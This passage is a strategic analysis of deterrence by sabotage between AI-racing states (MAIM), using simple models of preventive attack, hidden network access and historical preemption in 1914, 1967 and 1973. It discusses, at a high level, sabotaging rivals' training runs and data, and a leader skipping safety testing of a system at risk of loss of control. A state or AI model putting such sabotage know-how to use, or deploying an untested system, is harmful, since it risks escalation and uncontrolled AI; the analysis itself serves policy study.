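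The later version of the study, as quoted by Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, names four variables:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, including a conflict over excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger

Three of these have close counterparts in the model above, but the fourth does not, because the model assumes that the rising state will exploit its strength. Leaders do not always assume this about their rivals. For example, few people in London worry about the American nuclear arsenal.

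According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will cause explosive growth and bring decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from developing it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. The study also recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, which would make an attack less effective. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that teaching political leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more likely to attack.

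The model suggests one explanation for the finding about monopolies, which may seem surprising because much of the debate about MAIM concerns followers attacking leaders. If war costs each side 0.1, a monopolist that would win nine wars in ten has 90 points to lose and needs an expected loss of only 22 to justify attacking. A follower that would win one war in five needs an expected loss of 30 points but has only 20 to lose, so it is already too weak to benefit from preventive war. A monopolist would also know from experience what AGI could do, whereas a follower would be acting on a forecast.

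This comparison has limits. A follower with nuclear weapons is not weak in the sense the model requires, and it might value its survival far more than any share of a prize. In a prominent historical counterexample, the United States did not go to war to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949.

The final version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which Clark discussed in October 2025, has the same main conclusions as the May 2025 draft, but the wording of its abstract is broader. The draft aimed to explain the risks of "preventive war" and compared two kinds of war. The final version refers to "preventive military action" and finds that "preventive attacks" are likelier to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, but its low estimate is still for war.

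The difference matters because AI deterrence relies mostly on measures short of war. The probability of war between the United States and China can be low even when the probability that one of them will corrupt the other's training data is much higher.

Estimates of how likely preventive conflict is vary dramatically, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, which puts Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack: officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop work that looks harmless.

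Rendall and colleagues add that leaders might take that risk anyway, as American leaders did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Their point about science fiction is also weaker than it would have been a few years ago. They quote Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", from a *New York Times* report of September 2026. A president who means this literally already holds one of the beliefs that the RAND study considers dangerous.

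A follower might also have better options than attacking. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what they built, and then use it more effectively. Under that strategy, sabotage would damage the research that China hoped to acquire. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to superintelligence, allows that China might not risk an attack if it thought its own chances of winning the race were good enough. Each of these beliefs reduces the loss that China would expect from waiting, but could change quickly if the American lead grew.

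### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop a shift in power, so the closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published the first large statistical study of these attacks, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, in 2010. They examined pairs of countries year by year from 1941 to 2000 for cases in which one attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Including attacks that governments considered but rejected was useful because a list of bombings alone would have left out most of the evidence about restraint.

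They found that a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear program, or plan to, when the two had a history of violent conflict, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the state with the program was highly autocratic. This fits RAND's fourth variable, since a growing capability seems to provoke an attack mainly when it belongs to an enemy.

Past attacks on nuclear programs are an imperfect guide to a contest between the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. Many of those attacks, such as the Allied sabotage of a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1943 and Iraq's bombing of Iran's Bushehr reactor in the 1980s, took place in wars that had already begun for other reasons. A state that is already at war has little further escalation to fear. The targets also did not yet have nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both do.

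Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in 1981 shows how hard it can be to judge whether an attack worked. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources to reconstruct what followed. The attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path, but it also led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons program. The program was badly run, yet within a decade it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program.

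Israel had a clearer success in 2007, when it bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Syria did not rebuild it. But the Syrian program depended heavily on one site and on foreign help, so a single raid could do lasting damage. Iran, by contrast, had many facilities and its own trained scientists. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is thought to have destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more.

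In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and scientists, and the United States then bombed the main enrichment sites. A leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. Iran also suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify what had become of its highly enriched uranium. The attacks did not settle the dispute, and further strikes on Iran followed in 2026.

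If one period in the earlier calculation is a year, a three-month delay gains less than 3 percent of the benefit of permanent prevention, and a two-year delay gains 19 percent. An attacker may still think a delay worthwhile, particularly if it can strike again or expects a change of government. But Iran's case suggests that each attack can leave the attacker knowing less about what remains, which makes it harder to decide when to strike next.

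A short delay could matter more in AI than in the nuclear cases. Slowing Iraq's nuclear program did nothing to advance Israel's own, but a state that is six months behind in AI will end up ahead if it sets the leader back by nine months. The former leader would then have the same reason to strike before its rival's project succeeded.

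## How a threat of sabotage changes what the threatened project does

A government whose AI project is threatened with sabotage can slow the project down, negotiate, speed the project up, hide or protect it, or attack the forces that threaten it. Supporters of AI deterrence hope the government will slow down or negotiate. Barnett and Scher describe how restraint could spread without a treaty. Each state would police its own developers because it expected rivals to interfere with provocative work, and AI capabilities would stay low everywhere. But the same threat could instead lead a government to speed up its project.

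### When a threat makes speed pay

As an illustration, suppose a project needs 12 months to finish, a rival's attacks succeed at a constant rate of 10 percent a month, and one successful attack ends the project.

Chance of finishing = exp(−monthly rate × months)

Here exp(*x*) means the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Over 12 months the chance of finishing is exp(−1.2), or about 30 percent. If the government halves the time to six months, the chance rises to exp(−0.6), or about 55 percent, because the rival has less time to act, even if the government spends nothing on security. A threat that stays the same whatever the project does therefore gives the government a reason to rush.

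The formula assumes that the danger ends once the project is finished. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, gives a reason to think it might. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use the system to block the attack. If the rival could still disable the finished system, the state would gain less by sprinting.

Now suppose a faster project attracts more attacks. If doubling the speed raises the rate of successful attacks to 15 percent a month, the chance of finishing is 41 percent, so sprinting still helps. At 20 percent a month, the chance is back to 30 percent, and at 30 percent a month it falls to 17 percent. Sprinting stops helping only if doubling the speed at least doubles the rate of successful attacks.

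The rival may struggle to react that strongly because it first has to notice the sprint. If noticing takes four of the six months, the rival's success rate in the remaining two would have to reach 40 percent to bring the project's chance of finishing back down to 30 percent.

How a rival treats slow projects matters as much as how it treats fast ones. A cautious two-year project under the same 10 percent rate has only a 9 percent chance of finishing. The rate would have to fall to 2.5 percent to give it the same chance as the six-month sprint. A rival that wants restraint therefore has to attack fast projects harder and leave cautious ones mostly alone, and the government it threatens has to believe that it will do both.

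### Hiding, protecting and striking back

States seeking nuclear weapons have faced a similar choice. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, identifies four approaches: sprinting openly, hiding, hedging (keeping the option to build a bomb without committing to it), and sheltered pursuit, in which a more powerful state protects the program. NDU Press (2024), reviewing Narang's later book, describes a decision tree of five questions that leads a state to one of these approaches. One question is how vulnerable the state is to outside intervention.

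Secrecy usually slows a project down. In the example, a hidden project that takes 24 months is safer than the open 12-month project only if secrecy more than halves the rate of successful attack. It matches the six-month sprint only if secrecy cuts the rate by three quarters. A government might still choose to hide its project after an attack has shown how exposed it is, as Iraq did after the Osirak bombing, according to Braut-Hegghammer. An AI developer would have trouble concealing a large data center, because it uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, but could more easily conceal what a known data center was computing.

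Protection lowers the rate in the same formula. Mazarr recommends dispersing, concealing and hardening parts of the American AI industry. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors making the industry more resilient.

A government could instead attack the rival's hacking units. If this halved the rate to 5 percent, a 12-month project would have a 55 percent chance of finishing, the same as if the project had doubled its speed. But the rival might rebuild and try harder. If the rate rose to 15 percent, the chance would drop to 17 percent, and the government would also have started the conflict it was trying to avoid.

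### Whether sabotage would deter a determined builder

Soon after MAIM appeared, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* whether a threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They pointed out that a state that halts its AI program loses the program, which is roughly what it would lose to a successful attack, so it might as well keep going and hope to avoid one.

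Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* that make this objection easier to test. They use these payoffs to represent the view that states should race, which they reject. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They caution that only the order of these numbers means much, so the results below are also illustrative.

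Suppose the rival is holding back. If our state also holds back, it gets 3. If it races for 12 months, it has a 30 percent chance of finishing and getting 4. If sabotage only returns it to where it would have been had it held back, it gets 3 the other 70 percent of the time, for an average of 3.3. Racing is better, and would still be slightly better with a 1 percent chance of finishing, so the RAND objection is correct on these assumptions.

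The threat works better if sabotage leaves the racer worse off than if it had never raced. The racer may, for instance, have wasted a great deal of money or no longer trust its systems. If a sabotaged racer gets 2, the state gets an average of 2.6 from the 12-month project and prefers to hold back. But it gets an average of 3.1 from a six-month sprint, so it would sprint. To deter the sprint as well, sabotage would have to leave the racer with less than about 1.8.

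If its rival is racing, a side that holds back gets a payoff of 0, so sabotage won't make it stop if racing still yields more than 0. A government that attacks a foreign project while rushing ahead with its own is therefore unlikely to make the other side give up.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors stopping the development of superintelligence, reaches a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The paper distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes a project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the builder worse off even if the project succeeds. MIRI doubts that sabotage would make failure likely enough to deter a project, because developers watch training runs closely and can restore the last good copy of the model. Deterrence would then require threatening punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, with a much greater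 risk of escalation. MIRI acknowledges that cautious leaders might give up a project that looked likely to fail, even if the expected benefit justified trying.

The threat in the example is much weaker if sabotage only causes delay. If each successful attack delayed the project by three months instead of ending it, a project with 12 months of work would suffer 1.2 successful attacks on average and take about 15.6 months. A government pursuing a decisive strategic advantage would probably accept that delay, especially if it was slowing its rival by a similar amount.

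Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence at any cost. Rivals would use the escalation ladder to show the builder how strongly they objected. By tying their threats to especially risky methods, above all automated AI research, they would encourage the builder to choose safer ones. The builder would have to spend heavily on protection even if no attack came, leaving less for research. If it kept fortifying the project and refusing to negotiate, its rivals would have better evidence of hostile intent and a stronger case for escalating further.

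Suppose automated research would cut the 12-month project to four months. The effect of the threat depends on whether it targets automated research or the whole project.

| Threat | Method | Months | Monthly rate of successful attack | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all methods | Human-led research | 12 | 10% | 30% |
| Same for all methods | Automated research | 4 | 10% | 67% |
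| Aimed at automated research | Human-led research | 12 | 2% | 79% |
| Aimed at automated research | Automated research | 4 | 40% | 20% |

A threat against the whole project makes automated research much more attractive, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks and Khoja want, but a threat aimed at automated research makes the slower method the better choice. The narrower threat also partly answers the RAND objection, because giving up one method is a much smaller loss than giving up the project. The objection still holds against threats to the whole project.

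Under the targeted threat, the builder still has a 79 percent chance of success. That may suit a rival that mainly fears an accident, because the builder is using a safer method. But a rival that mainly fears domination gains an eight-month delay and will then probably face the system it was trying to prevent. Unless it can use those months to catch up, it has little reason to leave the slower project alone.

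*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that rivals would hold back. Its simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. The United States and China would gain the most economic growth by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. Adding "wonder weapons," repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. A builder that believes its rival is in this position will expect sabotage however carefully it behaves, and will go back to the first calculation, in which moving faster is the better choice. Root finds more room for cooperation when both countries also face shared dangers, such as misuse or AI systems that nobody controls.

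A targeted threat also works only if the builder understands which methods its rivals object to. Deniable sabotage is a poor way to steer a builder, because one that blames a ruined training run on faulty chips will learn nothing about those objections. The general risk of losing a project can still discourage a builder whoever is behind it, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on identifying the saboteur.

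The point about costs is sound, but a determined builder may still think protection worthwhile. Suppose an unprotected project takes 12 months and faces a 10 percent rate of successful attack each month, and fortification extends it to 15 months. Fortification improves the builder's chance of finishing if it cuts the monthly rate below 8 percent. If it halves the rate, that chance rises from 30 to 47 percent.

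A builder might also prefer a deal. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* sets out the premise that the United States would rather concede some AI development than fight China. In the payoffs above, each side gets 3 if both hold back under a deal and 2 if both race. The deal's survival depends on whether either side would gain from a secret sprint, and with a 55 percent chance of success it might.

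### Secret access that may not last

Much of the sabotage that MAIM relies on would begin with secret access to a rival's network, for example through an unknown software flaw or an insider. The rival may find and close that access at any time. An attacker that waits for the best moment could lose its access before using it, which strategists call a use-it-or-lose-it problem.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modeled this choice. Each year the attacker knows how much is at stake now, but knows only the odds of higher or lower stakes in future years. Two probabilities describe its access:

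- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that the access will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it now.
- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does use it.

The attacker chooses a threshold and uses the access only when the stakes reach it. If the threshold is low, the attacker may waste the access on something minor, but if it is high, the attacker may lose the access before anything important happens. Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the value of a gain next year relative to the same gain now.

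Value of the access = *qG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die roll sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6, and *w* is 0.9. With persistence of 0.8 and stealth of 0.4, the attacker does best to wait for a 3 or higher. Then *q* is 2/3 and *G* is 4.5, so the access is worth 3 / 0.52, or 5.77. It is worth 5.47 if the attacker strikes whatever the roll, and only 2.94 if it waits for a 6.

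With stealth still half of persistence, an attacker whose access has a persistence of 0.1 should use it immediately, however low the stakes. With a persistence of 1, it should wait until the stakes reach 4. Greater stealth favors earlier use, because an attacker that expects to use its access again has less reason to save it. Rare but very high stakes favor waiting. If the six results are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, the best threshold in the main example rises from the third result to the fourth.

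Axelrod and Iliev think Stuxnet fits the model. The worm relied on four previously unknown software flaws, so its persistence was probably low, but its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high. Under these conditions, the best choice in the model is to use the weapon early, as the attackers apparently did.

Their contrasting case is China's decision in 2010 to stop exporting rare earths, minerals used in electronics, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China controlled 97 percent of world exports and could probably have kept that leverage for years. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in supplies outside China. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for a more important dispute. A state that can cut off a rival's supply of AI chips has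 similar leverage, since using it openly would push the rival to find other suppliers.

The evidence on how long access lasts is old. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that researchers independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of hundreds of browser flaws over three years, which would put persistence close to 1. AI systems can now search for flaws on a large scale, and a developer can use them to check its own network. The model implies that when people search harder for flaws, persistence falls and attackers should act sooner.

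AI projects also differ from the die game in that a follower may expect the stakes to rise as the leader approaches success, rather than vary at random. Suppose sabotage is worth 10 today and would be worth 30 in six months. If the follower's access has a 90 percent chance of surviving each month, it has a 53 percent chance of lasting six months, so waiting is worth about 16. If the monthly chance is 80 percent, the six-month chance falls to 26 percent, so waiting is worth about 8 and the follower should attack now.

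A leader could therefore provoke an attack by improving its security. If it announced that it would rebuild its data center's network next month, the follower would expect to lose its access and would have to use it before then or not at all. The follower might also take the work as a sign that the leader was preparing to sprint. A quick, unannounced cleanup would give the follower less time to react, but could leave it suddenly unable to see what the leader was doing.

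The follower does have one good reason to hold off attacking, since it can often use the same access to spy on the leader's project. Spying may go unnoticed for years, but a ruined training run is likely to prompt a search for intruders. An attack could therefore lose the follower its best source of information when it most needs to know how far the project has got.

This makes the gradual escalation that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend harder to carry out by hacking. With stealth of 0.4, access has a 16 percent chance of surviving two uses in successive years. A follower would need several independent ways in, and it couldn't reveal any of them to prove its threat was real, because the leader would close them. Axelrod and Iliev's model leaves out such bargaining and the possibility that both sides have access to each other's networks. If they do, the mutual fear that Schelling described applies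 to that access too.

The leader can have a use-it-or-lose-it problem too, when it has a powerful system that it hasn't finished testing. Suppose deploying the system now carries a 20 percent chance of losing control of it, and three months of testing would reduce this to 5 percent. With no threat of sabotage, testing raises the chance of success from 80 to 95 percent. If sabotage that would destroy the system succeeds at a rate of 10 percent a month, the chance of finishing the tests and then keeping control is only 70 percent, so a leader that cares only about success would skip the tests. At 5 percent a month the chance is 82 percent, and testing is again better. A leader that considered losing control much worse than losing the project would test even under a greater threat of sabotage.

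## What 1914, 1967 and 1973 show about preemption

Leaders in a crisis have to guess how much they would gain by moving first. Governments made that guess in July 1914, June 1967 and October 1973, and historians can now compare those guesses with how much moving first actually helped.

### 1914: mobilization against the clock

On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, which declared war on Serbia a month later. Russia backed Serbia, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and France was allied with Russia. The continental armies relied on reservists, and governments had to call them up, equip them and send them to the frontier by train. Mobilization could multiply an army's strength within two weeks, so a government that began late risked facing a fully mobilized army with only its peacetime force.

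Germany had the tightest schedule. Its war plan, named after General Alfred von Schlieffen, sent most of the army west to defeat France while Russia was still assembling its forces. Each day Germany waited while Russia prepared reduced the time available to defeat France. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian rail junction at Liège before Belgium could organize its defense, so German mobilization led almost directly to an attack.

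Russia moved first. On July 24 and 25 its government decided on preliminary measures that would speed up a later mobilization, and it secretly sent out the first orders on July 25. German intelligence concluded on July 27 that the measures had begun. On July 29 Russia openly ordered a partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary alone. *Russian Mobilization* quotes Russian officers' technical objection that this would disrupt the machinery for a general mobilization, leaving Russia unable to defend its western frontier if Germany joined the war the next day. Russia ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. on July 30. Reliable confirmation reached Berlin at 11:45 the next morning, and Germany ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m. It declared war on Russia on August 1 and invaded Belgium on August 4.

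The people making these decisions believed that days and even hours mattered. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. A Russian minister predicted "certain catastrophe" if Russia waited. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told Austria-Hungary on July 30 that every hour of delay made the situation worse.

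In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) explains why European leaders in 1914 thought so little time mattered so much. He argues that the incentive to move first depends on how secretly a state can act, how far a secret start would change the balance of forces, and how much territory that change would let the state win or save. European leaders badly overestimated the territory at stake because they believed attackers would win quickly, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defenders stronger.

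In practice, a state could gain at most two to four days by mobilizing before a rival that was about to do the same. Van Evera calculates that governments detected most of each other's secret steps within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within a day or two. Even at the time, the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, seemed to think that Germany could start two or three days after Russia and still finish sooner. Surprise did help Germany capture Liège in time to advance into France, but the advance stalled and four years of trench warfare followed. Van Evera concludes that the war was preemptive only "in some modest measure."

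In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg, a scholar of international relations, doubts the stronger popular version of this story, in which railway timetables forced statesmen into war. He argues that Russian leaders knew their preliminary measures could provoke Germany, since they would otherwise have had no reason to hide them. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had assumed that Russia was bluffing. When he learned of the partial mobilization on July 29, he changed course, and at 3 a.m. the next day he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement.

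Trachtenberg believes this reversal shows that mobilization had two opposite effects. It convinced German leaders that Russia was serious, and without that threat they would have had little interest in negotiating. But it also convinced them that Russia was deeply hostile, which made a war now look better than a war later against a stronger Russia. The second effect prevailed in 1914, but he thinks events could easily have gone the other way.

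Two other contributors to the same forum, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, think Trachtenberg treats Germany too leniently. Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to any settlement because they wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. If he is right, the war was mainly preventive, and the order of the mobilizations hardly matters.

Van Evera and Trachtenberg are easier to reconcile. Both point to the secrecy of the Russian measures. Van Evera takes it as a sign that leaders valued a head start, and Trachtenberg as a sign that they knew the danger. Leaders can know that a step is dangerous and still take it because they overrate what it will gain them. They can also misjudge how long it will stay secret. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, apparently believed that general mobilization could begin quietly. Van Evera cites an account in which the German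 ambassador stunned Sazonov's ministry the next morning by walking in with one of the red posters calling up reservists across the city.

### 1967: an army that could not stay mobilized

In mid-May 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved his army into the Sinai Peninsula, toward Israel's border, and told the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave. On May 22 he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran, through which ships reached Israel's southern port of Eilat. The CIA's *The Middle Eastern Crisis* (1967) judged that Israeli threats against Syria had probably prompted the move into Sinai.

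Israel called up its reserves, who made up most of its army and a large part of its workforce. A document in the US National Archives probably records the views of Meir Amit, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. According to the document, Nasser had not needed to close the straits, because his army's presence in Sinai would ruin Israel's economy by forcing it to keep its reserves mobilized. The document also records the view that Israel should have struck a week or ten days earlier, when the Egyptian army was on the move and an attack would have thrown it into chaos, and that the Egyptians had since dug in.

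US officials were less worried. In late May the CIA estimated that Israel could defend itself against simultaneous attacks on all fronts, or hold any three fronts while mounting a major offensive on the fourth. Israel then sent a much gloomier estimate. CIA analysts took five hours to conclude that this was a political gambit to influence the US government, according to Brookings' *The CIA's overlooked intelligence victory in the 1967 war*. On May 26 President Lyndon Johnson told Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, "You will whip the hell out of them," as the History News Network recounts.

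The CIA was estimating who would win, but Israeli leaders also had to consider how many soldiers would die and how long the economy could stand still. On June 3 the CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967) reported a rapidly growing belief in Israel that time was running out and that the country must very soon either strike or obtain firm security guarantees from the West.

Israel struck on the morning of June 5. Its aircraft caught most of the Egyptian air force on the ground and destroyed about 300 planes that day, then did similar damage to the air forces of Jordan and Syria. According to an official's recollection in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, the White House had firm intelligence of an effective attack on Arab airfields by about 4:35 a.m. Washington time, less than three hours after the first bombs fell. Israel won the war in six days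 and captured Sinai, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

Striking first helped Israel more than even Amit had expected. On June 1 he told American officials that Israel would win in three to four weeks and lose about 4,000 military personnel, according to the CIA director's memorandum to Johnson, also in the National Archives. Roughly 800 Israeli soldiers died. (If Amit was also counting the wounded, his figure was much closer.) But if the American estimates were right, Israel would have won without the surprise, so striking first gave it a shorter war with fewer casualties.

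The evidence that Israel's 1967 attack was preemptive is mixed, although it is the standard example of preemption. The document that probably records Amit's views says that Nasser would not attack on the ground for the moment, but that a surprise Egyptian air strike was very possible. Menachem Begin, who sat in the cabinet that ordered the attack, said in a 1982 speech that the Egyptian deployments did not prove Nasser was about to attack. Fear of being struck was one motive among several, and the cost of staying mobilized gave Israel a reason to act soon even if no Egyptian attack was coming.

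### 1973: a warning and a refusal

Israel received a far clearer warning in 1973 and decided not to strike first. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* reconstructs the day from official records. Prime Minister Golda Meir's military secretary woke her at 3:50 a.m. on October 6 with a message from the head of the Mossad. A highly placed Egyptian informant had told him there was a 99 percent chance that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening.

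At 8:05 Meir met her senior ministers and generals. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, wanted a large-scale mobilization of the reserves and a preemptive air strike. He argued that the strike would destroy the Syrian air force, hit the anti-aircraft missiles and leave Israeli aircraft free to support the army. Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, opposed both the strike and a full mobilization. "They'll say we are the aggressors," he said, according to minutes that Ynetnews reported. Meir sided with Elazar on mobilization but put off a decision on the strike, which in practice meant rejecting it.

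Meir expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support within days. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had advised two Israeli ambassadors that Israel must never leave itself open to the accusation that it had started a war. The historian Hagai Tsoref adds that Meir and Dayan were also thinking about the negotiations that would follow the fighting.

At 10:15 Meir promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first, "although it would make the situation much easier for us." Kissinger had the promise relayed to the Soviet Union and Egypt, and told an Israeli diplomat that the United States was now committed to it. In Schelling's model, giving up the ability to attack by surprise can calm a rival acting from fear. Egypt and Syria wanted to recover land they had lost in 1967, so the assurance gave them no reason to stop. They attacked at 2 p.m., about four hours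 earlier than Israel's leaders had been told to expect.

Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days. Israel State Archives' *Extract from a meeting in Golda Meir's bureau, 9 October 1973* (2021) records that Meir was so anxious for American help that day that she suggested flying secretly to Washington for 24 hours to plead with President Richard Nixon. By October 12 ammunition had nearly run out and the promised American supplies had not arrived, according to Israel State Archives' *The Families and Soldiers are Waiting for the Magic Word*. It describes Meir as tormented by doubt about her refusal to strike first. A large American airlift began on October 14. Israel eventually pushed back both armies, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died.

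JTA's *Elazar Says Mrs. Meir Overruled His Recommendation for a Pre-emptive Strike* reported a later speech in which Elazar said that a first strike might have saved many lives. He may have been right, but the benefit is hard to estimate. Because the war started early, there would have been less time for the strike than he expected, and bombing Syria that morning would not have brought the reserves to the front any sooner. Nobody can know whether the United States would have withheld the airlift if Israel had attacked first.

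The simple threshold for attacking leaves out two losses that help to explain why Israel chose differently in 1967 and 1973. The first, *w*, is what a state loses by waiting, whether or not an attack comes. The second, *k*, is the support it loses by striking first. As before, *p* is the chance that the rival attacks, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the state's losses if it attacks alone, if only the rival attacks, and if both attack.

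Attacking is cheaper when *p* > (*a* + *k* − *w*) / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

In the earlier example, with *a* at 60, *b* at 100 and *c* at 80, the threshold was 75 percent. If waiting brings a loss of 30, as it might for a country whose workforce is in uniform, the threshold falls to 38 percent. If striking first instead brings a loss of 30 in support, the threshold rises above 100 percent, so the state should wait even when it is certain of being attacked. Meir's choice was consistent with the second case. She did not strike first, despite a 99 percent warning, because she thought American support was worth more than the military advantage of a few hours.

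### How often preemptive wars happen

Famous cases can make preemption look more common than it is. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 in a standard dataset, looking for those in which the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the 1967 war. That is 4 to 5 percent of the total, and even those three had other causes.

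Reiter attributes the rarity of preemptive war partly to the political costs of attacking first, which he illustrates with Israel's restraint in 1973. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues more generally that the advantage of striking first rules out a peaceful bargain only when it exceeds the costs of war, which seldom happens.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, arrives at a much higher figure because he counts preventive wars as well as preemptive ones. He took the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 and used existing databases that label each state as either satisfied with the status quo or trying to change it. He classed a war as preemptive or preventive when a satisfied state attacked a dissatisfied one. His best estimate is that 29 percent of the wars were one or the other, with a range of 19 to 33 percent. The databases don't record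 how imminent the threat was, so he cannot separate the two kinds. If Reiter's count is roughly right, most of Lindley's cases must be preventive.

The two counts suggest that closing windows cause more wars than fear of an imminent attack does. Lindley also found that the states starting these wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, which he takes as a sign of desperation. This is in some tension with RAND's expectation that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

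Neither count measures how often a crisis with a strong first-strike advantage ends in an attack, because that would also require counting the crises that ended peacefully. Both datasets include only wars, so they leave out attacks that never led to one, such as the sabotage that AI deterrence mostly relies on.

### How an AI crisis would compare

In a 2023 interview with *The Economist*, Kissinger compared relations between the United States and China to the situation before the First World War, and said that rapid progress in AI left the two countries only five to ten years to find a way to get along. He was comparing the general state of relations. When the three crises are compared with an AI crisis in detail, some details match better than others.

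| | 1914 | 1967 | 1973 | AI crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of waiting** | Lost days of mobilization | An economy without its workers | Loss of surprise | Idle data centers for a leader that pauses, a growing gap for a follower |
| **Warning** | Detected within hours or days | Troops moved openly into Sinai | An informant, about ten hours ahead | Construction is visible, but computation is not |
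| **Head start** | Two to four days | Hours | Hours | Hours for hacking, months for development |
| **Outside support** | Britain | United States | United States | Allies and suppliers of chips |

A leader that paused its AI project during a crisis would be in a position somewhat like Israel's in May 1967. If it shut down a $50 billion data center with a useful life of five years, the data center would lose about $27 million in value each day, before counting lost customers, and the government would face growing pressure to end the crisis by agreement or by force. A follower can easily keep hidden access to the leader's network. But if the leader keeps working, the follower falls further behind each week, so it also has a reason not to wait.

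AI projects have no equivalent of the red posters in St. Petersburg, because a rival can see a data center but not what it is computing. This removes the sudden public signal that set off Germany's response in 1914, but it also makes it harder for a government to be confident that nothing has started. In 1912, Russia discovered that Austria-Hungary had secretly mobilized in the border region of Galicia without Russian intelligence noticing. According to Van Evera, the Russian command resolved never to be caught that way again, which helps to explain its haste in 1914. A government that learned late about a rival's AI breakthrough might also act on weaker evidence the next time.

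The largest difference between these cases and AI is the value of a head start. Israel's 1967 strike worked because it caught aircraft during the few hours when they were parked and helpless, and destroyed the forces that would have hit back. Training an AI system takes weeks or months, and sabotaging it does not usually disarm the victim. A government that suspected a rival's project could usually take days to check its evidence and consult allies without losing much. Hours would matter mainly in a contest between hacking units, where one side could lock the other out of its networks, or if AI research became so fast that a few days brought a large gain.

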